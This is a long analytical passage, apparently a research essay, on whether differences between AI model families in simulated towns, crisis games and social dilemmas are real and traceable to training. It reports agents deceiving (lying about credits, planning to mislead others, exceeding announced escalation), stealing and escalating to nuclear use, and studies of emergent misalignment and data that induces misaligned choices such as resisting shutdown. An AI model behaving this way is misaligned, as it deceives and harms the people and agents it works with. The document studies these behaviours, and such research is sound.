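GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. A study that used only one kind of scenario would have misjudged how GPT-5.2 behaves.

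The samples are small. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.06 for the difference between GPT's results with and without a deadline, and the same for Claude's. The two tests partly use the same games, since Claude beat GPT three times without a deadline and lost to it three times with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have affected the results. No pair of models played the same scenario twice, so chance variation can't be estimated.

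Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT in 64%. Each model made 14 appearances, counting self-play as two, so the gap between Claude and GPT is three games. Claude never reached all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents escalated its choice. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that were concessions or surrender.

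The setting seems to matter more than any of these differences. In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate in one of more than 700 decisions. At that rate, a player would escalate in only about 2% of games that lasted 16 turns, which is roughly the average length of Payne's games. The comparison is loose because the choices and the models also differ, but the gap between 2% and 64% is much larger than the gap between 64% and 86%.

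Changing the rules of a game can also change the gap between two models. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played the board game Diplomacy 20 times as France against the same opponents. Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when negotiation was off (*p* = 0.021), but by only 0.65 when it was on (*p* = 0.79).

### The rankings side by side

The table compares the four families from Emergence World, with the highest value first.

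| Setting | Runs | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World | 1 published per town | Fewest crimes | Claude, GPT, Grok, Gemini |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 5 per model | Final balance | Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| Payne, no deadline | 4 to 6 games against rivals | Share won | Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| Payne, deadline | 6 to 8 games against rivals | Share won | GPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Payne, all games | 14 appearances per model | Least tactical nuclear use | GPT, Gemini, Claude |
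| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | 20 games per model, at low and high risk | Contribution | Grok, Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | 110 games per model, at all risk levels | Expected payoff | Gemini, GPT, Claude, Grok |
| Willis and colleagues, public goods | 512 group-minded strategies | Cooperation | Claude, GPT, Gemini |
| Willis and colleagues, other two games | 512 group-minded strategies each | Cooperation | GPT, Claude, Gemini |

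Claude leads both in the shop and in crises without a deadline. Both reward a player that pursues a goal steadily over a long period. But that is an advantage in competence, and Claude won in the crises by escalating, so those wins should not be counted as further evidence that Claude is peaceful, as it appeared to be in Emergence World. The table omits GovSim because its models are two years old, and The Energy Society because none of these four families took part.

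The two collective-risk games are the closest match, and both include Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the three model families they share, GPT is the most cooperative in one game and the least cooperative in the other, although there all three are within one unit of each other. The rules also differ, since Willis and colleagues' version requires half of the players to contribute in every round, while the other requires contributions to reach a total by the end. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, sensibly concludes that evaluations should specify the environment instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model.

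### One model per company

Most of these studies use one model from each company and then call it Claude, Gemini or GPT. Suppose a model's score consists of an overall mean, an effect *F* of its family and an effect *V* of the particular version. The difference between one model from family A and one from family B is then

(*F*_A − *F*_B) + (*V*_A − *V*_B)

Only the first bracket is about the families. More runs reduce the chance variation in each score but don't change *V*, because every run uses the same version.

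GovSim shows how large *V* can be. It tested three Claude models and four GPT models, so a researcher who picked one of each could have made 12 comparisons. The GPT model survived more often in seven of them, the Claude model in three, and two were ties. On average, the GPT models survived in 25% of runs and the Claude models in 16%. This nine-point gap is much smaller than the standard deviation between models within either family, which is about 26 points.

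These seven models are not a random sample from two families. They differ in size and age, and someone choosing a model today would be unlikely to consider the weakest. Matching models by size or price would remove some of the variation, but companies don't sell matching ranges. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is unusually careful to limit its claims to the five models it tested.

### Is there anything that recurs?

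A prompt used in only one simulation cannot explain a difference that recurs in independent ones. Emergence World's line about social dominance may have made Gemini's agents more likely to punch their neighbours, but it had no effect on the separate nuclear crisis simulation that Payne wrote.

The evidence for a recurring trait is strongest for Gemini, because Payne tested Gemini 3 Flash, the same model used in the Gemini town. It did what it had announced only 50% of the time, compared with 72–75% for Claude and GPT, and was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between older models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After defecting against a cooperative partner, OpenAI's model returned to cooperation 32% of the time and Gemini did so 16% of the time. Including the three games in Willis and colleagues'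 study, a Gemini model was less cooperative or less reliable than its rivals in several settings built by different teams.

There are exceptions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 99.7% of Gemini's players paid exactly their fair share in every round. Gemini used tactical nuclear weapons in slightly fewer games than Claude, and its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma softened in some tournaments. Part of its volatility in the crises may also come from the role it played, since Payne's prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader, it too talked about exploiting a reputation for being unpredictable.

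Claude models may also have a pattern of avoiding the most extreme act while misleading others when it benefits them. Claude agents broke no laws in their own town but lied about their credits, a Claude shopkeeper broke a promise to save money, and a Claude national leader avoided all-out war but often went further than it had announced. The leader's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but exceeded them 70% of the time at middle levels. The three results come from three different versions of Claude, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one version. But this description was written after the results were known, and with so many behaviours on record, it is easy to find a pattern that fits.

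A few matching rankings are weak evidence, even when nobody picked the trait after seeing the results. If three models were ranked randomly and independently in three games, there would be a one in nine chance that the same model came last in all three. Large samples within each game don't help, because they don't show whether the order carries over to new games.

Recurrence also can't rule out causes other than training that accompany a model from one simulation to the next, such as its settings. The Grok agents in both Emergence World's Grok town and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* ran without reasoning, so any habit they shared could have come from that setting. They shared very little. Grok's reputation for violence comes from a single environment. The evidence that Gemini is less cooperative is stronger, but it comes from different versions of Gemini, several of them small and cheap.

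## Can a difference be traced to fine-tuning or training data?

Even if Gemini models proved less cooperative than their rivals in every simulated town and game, we still wouldn't know what Google did to cause this. The cause could be the text Gemini learned from, the answers it was trained to imitate, the behaviour it was rewarded for, or its size.

### One equation, five unknowns

Let *Y*_A − *Y*_B be the true difference in average outcomes between two companies' models, with the same prompts and settings. If we ignore interactions, it is the sum of the effects of everything that the companies did differently:

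*Y*_A − *Y*_B = Δ_text + Δ_size + Δ_examples + Δ_rewards + Δ_reasoning

The five terms stand for the effects of pretraining text, of size and architecture, of the example answers used in fine-tuning, of the rewards used in preference training and reinforcement learning, and of training in step-by-step reasoning. If model A's towns have 10 more crimes, the five effects could be 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, or 2 each, or 30, −20, 0, 0 and 0. More runs can't help us choose between these, and including two more companies would add two equations and ten unknowns.

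Companies keep most details of their training data and fine-tuning secret. Even if they published everything, we would know how the training of two models differed, but we would still have to train more models to find out which difference caused them to behave differently.

### What does a constitution prove?

Some companies publish descriptions of the behaviour they want from their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The behaviour described in Claude's constitution includes avoiding harm, but this does not by itself show that the document caused the Claude town's lack of crime.

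A constitution is good evidence of what a company intended, but it doesn't show that the training worked or that the model would have behaved differently without it. Under its constitution, Claude should also be honest, yet agents in the Claude town lied about their credits. An explanation that attributes the absence of crime to the constitution also has to account for this lying.

Comparing models before and after training on a constitution can show what the training causes. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports such a comparison for three models. The researchers ranked character traits by how much each model preferred to express them. Before training, the average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After character training with the same constitution, it was 0.87. This is good evidence that training on a written document can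 make different models more alike. But the researchers tested each model as a single assistant, so we don't know whether a town of these models would also have become more peaceful.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Some developers of open models release checkpoints from several stages of training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Each lineage has a base model that has only been pretrained, a version then trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards.

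Copies of each checkpoint played seven social dilemmas against one another for 200 rounds, with five runs at each of 84 payoff settings. The agents could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. This table shows how much a longer history changed cooperation, averaged over the six games with two possible actions:

| Stage | Change in cooperation (mean ± standard deviation across lineages) | Lineages where cooperation fell |
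|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 ± 3.9 points | 2 of 7 |
| After imitation | −8.1 ± 5.5 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 ± 6.4 points | 7 of 7 |

Fine-tuning therefore seems to make agents more likely to stop cooperating when they can see more of the past. Most of the change appears at the imitation stage, but with only seven lineages its size is very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the extra decline runs from almost zero to about 14 points.

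The comparison is hard to interpret because base models, which have learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, make poor agents. In the public goods game, three of the seven base models contributed in 98% to 100% of rounds, whatever the payoffs. One of them, SmolLM2, also cooperated at least 99% of the time in four other games. Yet in the traveller's dilemma, where cooperating means making a high claim, its average claim was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A generous player would be unlikely to undercut its partner like this, so SmolLM2 may have chosen options because of their label or their place in the list.

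If so, its tiny response to a longer history doesn't show that its cooperation was stable. It may not have been playing the game, and fine-tuning partly taught models to take the rules into account. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that language models' tendency to cooperate predates alignment training, and its argument has the same problem. Base models that contribute almost every time seem to support it, but a base model that always picks the first option would produce the same result if contributing were listed first.

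In Emergence World, a base model would also have to choose among more than 120 tools and call them in the right format, so if a town of base models died out, we would learn very little about how fine-tuning changes a model's willingness to share.

Base models are more useful for predicting people's choices than for acting in a simulation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predicted people's choices in games. In games with several rounds, base models beat their fine-tuned counterparts by 9.7 to 1. The fine-tuned models did better in simpler games and in the first round, before the players had any history.

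Fine-tuning also had very different effects in different lineages. These are the shares of rounds in which models contributed to the public good when contributing paid best and they could see forty rounds:

| Lineage | Base | After imitation | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
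| Zephyr | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

From the first training stage to the last, contributions fell in four lineages, including DeepSeekMath, and rose in three, including Zephyr. So we can't tell whether fine-tuning raised or lowered a model's contributions just from knowing that a company fine-tuned it.

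Comparing checkpoints has other limits. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses checkpoints to study how models reason about other people's beliefs, points out that comparing a base model with a later version shows only the combined effect of every stage in between. Even a single stage combines a choice of data with a training method. Published checkpoints also don't always follow directly from one another. For example, SmolLM2's imitation checkpoint was built on a version with a longer context than the base model that Liu and colleagues tested.

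But these experiments measure what happens when agents interact, which matters because single decisions can be misleading. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to accept a loss so that everyone benefits. After preference or reward training, models volunteered 2.7 points more often than after imitation alone when asked for a single decision, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play. In all seven lineages, this difference was lower in repeated play than in single decisions.

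### One model, two sets of documents

Researchers can also fine-tune copies of one model on different data, which lets them choose exactly what differs. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B and then measured how the copies behaved in groups.

Kumar and colleagues started with 1,625 scenarios in which people use AI chatbots, such as a researcher who wants a survey of a field. From these they generated matched sets of articles, policy briefs and forum threads that differed in the users' motives. In the prosocial set, researchers wanted to make findings accessible to others, while in the antisocial set they wanted to mislead funders and put competitors at a disadvantage. Each set had 12,358 documents, and the team trained three copies of the model on each set.

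They then put the copies in GovSim's fishery.

| Group of five agents | Runs that lasted 12 months | Mean months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five prosocial copies | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial copies | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four originals and one prosocial copy | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four originals and one antisocial copy | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

In the first month, the single antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons while its neighbours took 10 each, the sustainable share. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. The documents were about people using chatbots, but they changed how the agents behaved when sharing a lake.

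This is the strongest evidence in this section that training data can change how a simulated society turns out. The documents came from the same scenarios, and the last two rows of the table differ by only one agent. However, five prosocial copies did worse than five originals, so the extra training probably damaged something besides the models' view of people. Some trained copies produced document-like text or broke the simulation's format. Kumar and colleagues briefly trained every model, including the original, on tool calls, which reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. Comparing the prosocial copies with the antisocial ones is therefore safer than comparing either with the original.

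The content of the documents also mattered. Another set of copies was trained on text about AI systems that misbehave. Five of 15 groups with one of these copies and four originals lasted the year, and the copy rarely planned to deceive anyone. Kumar and colleagues also trained copies on sad stories about people's bad luck, to check whether gloomy text alone would have the same effect, but they couldn't get meaningful results from these copies in the fishery. Replacing one agent had similar effects in a second model, OLMo 3.1, but even groups made up only of the original model collapsed half the time.

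Rewards can also change how agents treat one another. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with eight random seeds per method. Agents trained for their own rewards tended to exploit their partners in a game of trust and sharing, while agents rewarded for the players' combined score cooperated. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media, and misaligned behaviour, such as deception, increased in nine of ten cases. A company could therefore make a model less honest by rewarding it for winning, even if no training text recommends dishonesty.

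Most other fine-tuning studies of this kind test one model at a time. Many are about emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and 13 training datasets. Some models were much more susceptible than others, with no clear relation to size. Deception increased fairly consistently, but every model also became less coherent, and in a simulated town incoherence might be mistaken for misbehavior.

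The researchers trained each combination of model and data only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance in the training. Another risk is that an effect comes from the length of the training examples rather than their content. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), answer lengths in the training data largely explained why a few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. Once the lengths were comparable, the models could be misaligned again. To attribute an effect to what documents are about, researchers have to match everything else about them. Kumar and colleagues did roughly balance the lengths of their documents.

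### Does training in reasoning make models selfish?

Switching reasoning on or off at run time doesn't show how training in reasoning changed the weights. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* also links reasoning models to less cooperation. But both studies compare finished models that also differ in other ways.

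Two of the lineages that Liu and colleagues studied come closer to isolating the effect. DeepSeekMath's last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics. It reduced average cooperation from 45% to 24% across the five games in which all players have the same choices. Nemotron-Cascade has separate checkpoints for several kinds of reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues tested them in the same five games with similar payoffs:

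| Nemotron-Cascade checkpoint | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Base | 46.0% |
| After imitation | 45.5% |
| After training on human preferences | 38.6% |
| After training to follow instructions | 53.1% |
| After training on mathematics | 54.2% |
| After training on programming | 53.4% |
| After training on software repair | 52.0% |

Training on mathematics made almost no difference here, and training to follow instructions made the largest change. Nemotron-Cascade may have had less to learn from its mathematics stage because the examples it imitated earlier already included reasoning. But each lineage is a single training run, so chance could also have contributed. In any case, we can't assume that reasoning training reduces cooperation in every model.

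*Same Method, Different Task* suggests the more precise prediction that better reasoning moves behaviour towards whatever a game's stated incentives reward. DeepSeekMath fits this fairly well. After its training on mathematics, its average contribution to the public good fell from 36% to 4%. In the assurance game, where joining a project benefits a player if enough others join, cooperation fell only from 82% to 75%. The reasoning models that always cooperated in the harmony game also fit the prediction. If it is right, the same training could make agents steal in a town where theft benefits them and behave well in one where it doesn't.

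### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

Many stories on the internet depict AI systems turning on people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that such stories are self-fulfilling, because a model may learn from them how AI systems are expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch.

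Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary text. For another, Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. All the models then answered questions about situations such as being shut down, choosing between one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in only some of the questions, so the rest show whether the effects carried over. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

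| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones affected behaviour in the other situations. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning. When the prompt also asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

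After fine-tuning, the model trained on the bad examples made *fewer* misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. So even if we knew that a company's pretraining text contained many stories about dangerous AI, we couldn't tell whether they had made its finished model better or worse.

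These are answers to single questions with two options, with no other agents involved. The published error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across repeated pretraining runs. Repeating the pretraining would take a lot of compute, since each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip. The closest evidence from groups comes from Kumar and colleagues, who fine-tuned their copies of Qwen on some of the same text about misbehaving AI. Groups of five such copies exhausted the lake in all 15 runs. But this text came after the rest of Qwen's training, when it may have a different effect than it does during pretraining.

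### Could the same thing have happened in Grok?

These experiments show that training documents and rewards can change how agents treat one another, but not which of them, if any, caused the fights in the Grok town. Establishing that would require checking whether Grok was trained with similar documents or rewards, and whether that training led to the fights.

We could blame text about badly behaved AI, for example, only if we knew that Grok's training included enough of it and that the effect survived xAI's later training. A small amount may be enough. Kumar and colleagues replaced 1% of a stream of web text with antisocial documents, and the share of answers that endorsed the documents' view of users rose from 13% to 64%. But the models' behaviour in a trust game didn't follow the same pattern as their stated beliefs. Tice and colleagues found that later training can even reverse an effect,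 and no outsider knows what later training Grok had.

The outcome alone is also a poor clue to which training data caused it. Five copies of Qwen ruined the fishery every time, whether they had been trained on documents about antisocial people or about misaligned AI. The agents' notes were more informative, because plans to deceive were common after one kind of training and rare after the other. In Emergence World, too, the logs may narrow down the possible causes more than the death toll does.

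### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Influence functions take a different approach. They start from a finished model and estimate how its answer would change if a particular document had been missing from its training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document and *z*′ is the answer we want to explain. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and the gradient ∇*L* describes how that loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse converts one document's gradient into a shift in the weights. A positive score means the answer would be less likely without the document. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives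 the estimated change in the loss on the answer if the document were removed.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is the number it predicts. Its loss is half the squared error, and its training data are 1, 2 and 6, so the best weight is their average, 3. The answer we want to explain is 5, which has a loss of 2 at that weight, and *H* is 1.

| Number left out | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
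|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.33 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| 6 | +2.00 | +4.13 |

The formula correctly identifies 6 as the number that helped and puts all three in the right order, but it underestimates the largest effect by half. It is exact only for very small changes to the training data.

The formula has other problems when applied to language models. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It can miss the combined effect of a group of documents, and retraining with a different random seed can change the result.

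Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the method works in practice. They removed every sentence with a particular feature, such as a reflexive like "himself", from the training data of small models and retrained them. This confirmed which abilities depended on those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each test item had the feature. These are the best results for their largest models:

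| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten with the feature |
|---|---|
| "There are few" but not "there are all" | up to 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions, and words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | up to 26% |

Some of the misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, one of the approximations mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, higher than influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, and their models were similar to GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

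Checking influence scores by retraining takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 hours of processor time. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

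A disposition would be even harder to trace than a fact. The documents that led Kumar and colleagues' antisocial agents to overfish would be about job applications or literature reviews, not fishing, so a reader might well dismiss the correct answer as an error. Outsiders also can't use the method on Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT-5-mini, because it requires both the weights and the training text.

### Which documents made Kade steal?

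Even a company with full access to a model and its training data would find a 15-day simulation much harder to explain than a single sentence the model wrote. The sentence answers a fixed prompt and has a definite probability, which researchers can differentiate with respect to the model's weights. A simulated town's crime count depends on thousands of answers, each of which changes later prompts.

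In principle, the formula can be extended. If *Y* is the number of crimes in a run of a single-model town, *a*ₜ is the action on turn *t* and *h*ₜ is the prompt for that turn, the gradient of the average crime count is

∇E[*Y*] = E[*Y* × Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)]

This could replace the gradient of the answer's loss in the influence formula. But it is an average over all the ways the town could have gone, and each run gives only one noisy sample of it. Each sample is a sum with a term for every action in the town, and most of those actions have nothing to do with crime. A company would therefore need to run the town many times before it could start looking for the documents responsible. As of early October 2026, nobody was known to have tried this with a simulated society.

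In a town that mixes models from different companies, the agents also have different training data. Akkil and colleagues report that Kade, a Claude agent, stole from Flora on Day 10. Anthropic could take Kade's prompt from just before the theft and compute influence scores, which estimate how much each training document raised the probability of the theft. But the prompt presumably included a record of Flora, a Gemini agent, burning down Kade's home. To explain why Flora set the fire, Anthropic would need Google's training data as well as its own. Different training data might also have led Kade to treat Flora differently in the first week, in which case the Day 10 prompt might never have existed. The influence scores would miss these earlier effects because they take everything in the prompt, including the fire, as given.

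## What experiment would support an attribution?

By running more towns, outsiders can learn a good deal about whether the model caused the fights in the Grok town, but they can't trace those fights to particular training documents. The design below uses the four models and ten roles from Emergence World. It could support the claims that the towns would differ in the same way if rerun, that the model configuration caused the difference, and that the weights caused it. It could also show whether the difference holds across prompts and populations, though not in other environments. A claim about a particular stage or body of training would still need models that differ only in that training.

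### Choose the outcome before the first run

Akkil and colleagues publish eleven indicators for five towns, which form ten pairs, so there are 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons. If the models did not differ, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 5.5 "significant" differences on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be 1 − 0.95¹¹⁰, or 99.6%. The real chance is lower because the pairs share towns and a town that dies out early scores badly on several indicators at once, but the average is still 5.5.

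With so many indicators, it is also easy to find a striking result for almost any town. Gemini's agents, for example, declared the most relationships with one another, 43 of a possible 90. Among the three towns with survivors, the mixed town had the busiest and most unequal economy.

Researchers can publish their main outcome and planned test before the first run, so that the results don't influence which ones they choose. The number of agents alive on the last day would be a good main outcome because the harness records it and nobody has to interpret it. Bin Tareaf deposited SILICA's main outcomes and analysis code about three hours before its first run.

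The other outcomes are still worth reporting with a correction. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 110 gives 0.00045. A test that uses only the ranking of the runs would need at least eight runs per model to get below that, even if every run of one model scored higher than every run of the other. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at or below 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its position, and accepts every result up to that point. Under fairly general conditions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to at most 5%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of chatbot testing, applies it to the main tests and labels the rest exploratory.

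### Separate the model from everything around it

Researchers have to run each town several times from the beginning, because only repeated full runs show whether the difference would recur. They should start the towns in groups, with one town per model, so that a week of alarming news or a fault in the harness affects every model.

To show that the model configuration caused the difference, researchers also have to give every town the same harness, resources and starting state. They should remove the model's name from the prompt, or use one invented name everywhere. A few extra towns with the true names would show how much the names matter.

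Attributing the difference to the weights requires further controls, such as setting the same context limit for every model and running each one with reasoning on and off where its developer allows that.

The experiment needs at least three versions of the prompt. These could be the original, one without the invitations to violence, and one written from scratch by someone who hasn't seen the results. Running every model under every version, which is called a crossed design, shows whether the difference between models persists when the prompt changes.

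Roles matter most in mixed towns, where each model plays only some of the characters. Rotating the models solves this. In the table, the first row is the published mixed town and the other three are new:

| Town | Genome, Anvil, Blackbox | Anchor, Flora, Mira | Kade, Lovely | Horizon, Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5-mini |
| 2 | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5-mini | Grok |
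| 3 | Claude | GPT-5-mini | Grok | Gemini |
| 4 | GPT-5-mini | Grok | Gemini | Claude |

After four towns, every character has run once on every model. If Flora and Mira commit most of the crimes in all four towns, their roles are the more likely cause, but if most of the crimes come from whichever characters are running on Gemini, the model is the more likely cause. Each rotation needs several runs. Later rotations should also change which characters share a model, because Flora and Mira share one in all four towns. Roytburg and Ippolito used 12 of the 24 possible assignments in their four-model networks.

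Rotated towns and single-model towns together vary the population. A third kind of town, with one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, would show how Grok behaves when its neighbours rarely start fights.

Finally, outcomes such as deception have to be judged, and the judges should be models from more than one family. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares how models from seven providers scored the same texts. It splits the variance in their scores into differences between texts, differences between providers, and a remainder that includes providers' reactions to particular texts. Differences between texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but the paper describes sentiment as an exception.

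When researchers compare towns, the main danger is a judge that treats some models' writing differently from others'. Leniency towards Gemini's style, for example, can change the ranking, while equal strictness with everyone raises every town's count by a similar amount. Adding judges doesn't automatically fix this, since they may share a bias, so researchers should also check a sample of the labels against the town's own records.

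### Analyse runs instead of actions

Suppose four models each run five times under three prompts. Let *Y*ᵢⱼₖ be the outcome of run *k* with model *i* and prompt *j*, such as the town's number of crimes. Each town contributes one value, however many actions its agents took:

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + *M*ᵢ + *P*ⱼ + (*MP*)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

These are the same parts as in the earlier example with two prompts: the overall mean, the effects of the model and the prompt, their interaction, and chance variation between runs. In a mixed-effects model, some terms are fixed and others are random. Here *M*ᵢ is fixed, because the researchers want to know about these four language models. The prompt, interaction and run effects are random draws with mean zero and variances σ²_P, σ²_MP and σ²_run. The prompt and interaction effects are random because the three prompts represent all the prompts someone might have written.

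With *J* prompts and *K* runs per prompt, the estimated difference between two models has a standard error of

√[2 × (σ²_MP/*J* + σ²_run/(*JK*))]

The average effect of the prompt has dropped out, because both models ran under the same prompts. More runs shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 20 crimes and chance one of 40:

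| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Towns for four models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 60 | 21.9 crimes |
| 5 | 3 | 60 | 19.3 crimes |
| 3 | 20 | 240 | 17.9 crimes |
| 12 | 5 | 240 | 11.0 crimes |

With only three prompts, no number of reruns could bring the standard error below 16.3. Five prompts with three runs each would be a better use of 60 towns than three prompts with five runs each.

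If the researchers only want to compare the models under those three prompts, the interaction is part of the difference they are measuring, not a source of error, and the standard error falls to 14.6. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend stating the statistical model explicitly. NIST's *New Report*, its summary of the paper, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

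Without the interaction term, the unexplained variation would include any interaction effect as well as noise between repeats. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) gives the same caution about its own simpler analysis.

Crime totals are also hard to model because they can't fall below zero and often include a few very high values. A generalised linear mixed model handles such counts by modelling the logarithm of the expected count. But if Claude's towns never record a crime, the estimated ratio of Grok's crimes to Claude's grows without limit. A Bayesian model avoids this by starting from a stated range of plausible effects. The UK's AI Security Institute offers a Bayesian framework called HiBayES for evaluation data with several levels, such as repeated questions within subjects.

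Towns that collapse early need separate analysis. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) first records whether each run beats a trivial score, then measures the variation among the runs that do. Researchers could report how often towns collapse and then how much crime the surviving ones have. The second figure can mislead because the surviving towns are a selected group. If only Grok's calmest towns survive, Grok will look calmer than it is. The paper reports its results with and without the selection for this reason.

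In the rotated mixed towns, researchers can analyse each agent's crimes with a term for its role and a random term shared by all agents in the same run. Without the shared term, the analysis would treat ten agents in one town as ten independent experiments. Repeating the analysis with each model left out in turn also helps. When Roytburg and Ippolito did this for their two-model networks, the choice of models explained 27.8% of the variance with every model included, 27.2% without gpt-oss and 40.8% without Magistral.

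### What would 60 towns cost?

Running each combination of four models and three prompts five times would take 60 towns. Emergence World logged 70,489 actions in five towns, or about 14,100 each, so 60 towns would produce about 846,000 actions. That may be too low, since two of the five towns died within a week. If each action took one request with a 10,000-token prompt, and input tokens cost $1 per million, the prompts would cost about $8,500. A more expensive model or a longer prompt would raise the cost in proportion.

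Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. The towns run in real time, so running 60 of them one after another would take almost two and a half years. Running them all at once would take 15 days, if the providers allowed that many requests.

Testing every combination of prompt, name, role and setting would soon require hundreds of towns, but researchers don't need every combination. They could run 100 towns under one prompt: the 60 with hidden names, five runs of each rotated mixed town, and five runs per model with true names.

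Some research groups can't afford this, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) acknowledges that repeated runs are a real burden in academic settings. But the number of runs depends on the size of the difference. The study estimates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% threshold. They fit the standard formula

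*n* ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where *n* is the number of runs per model, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

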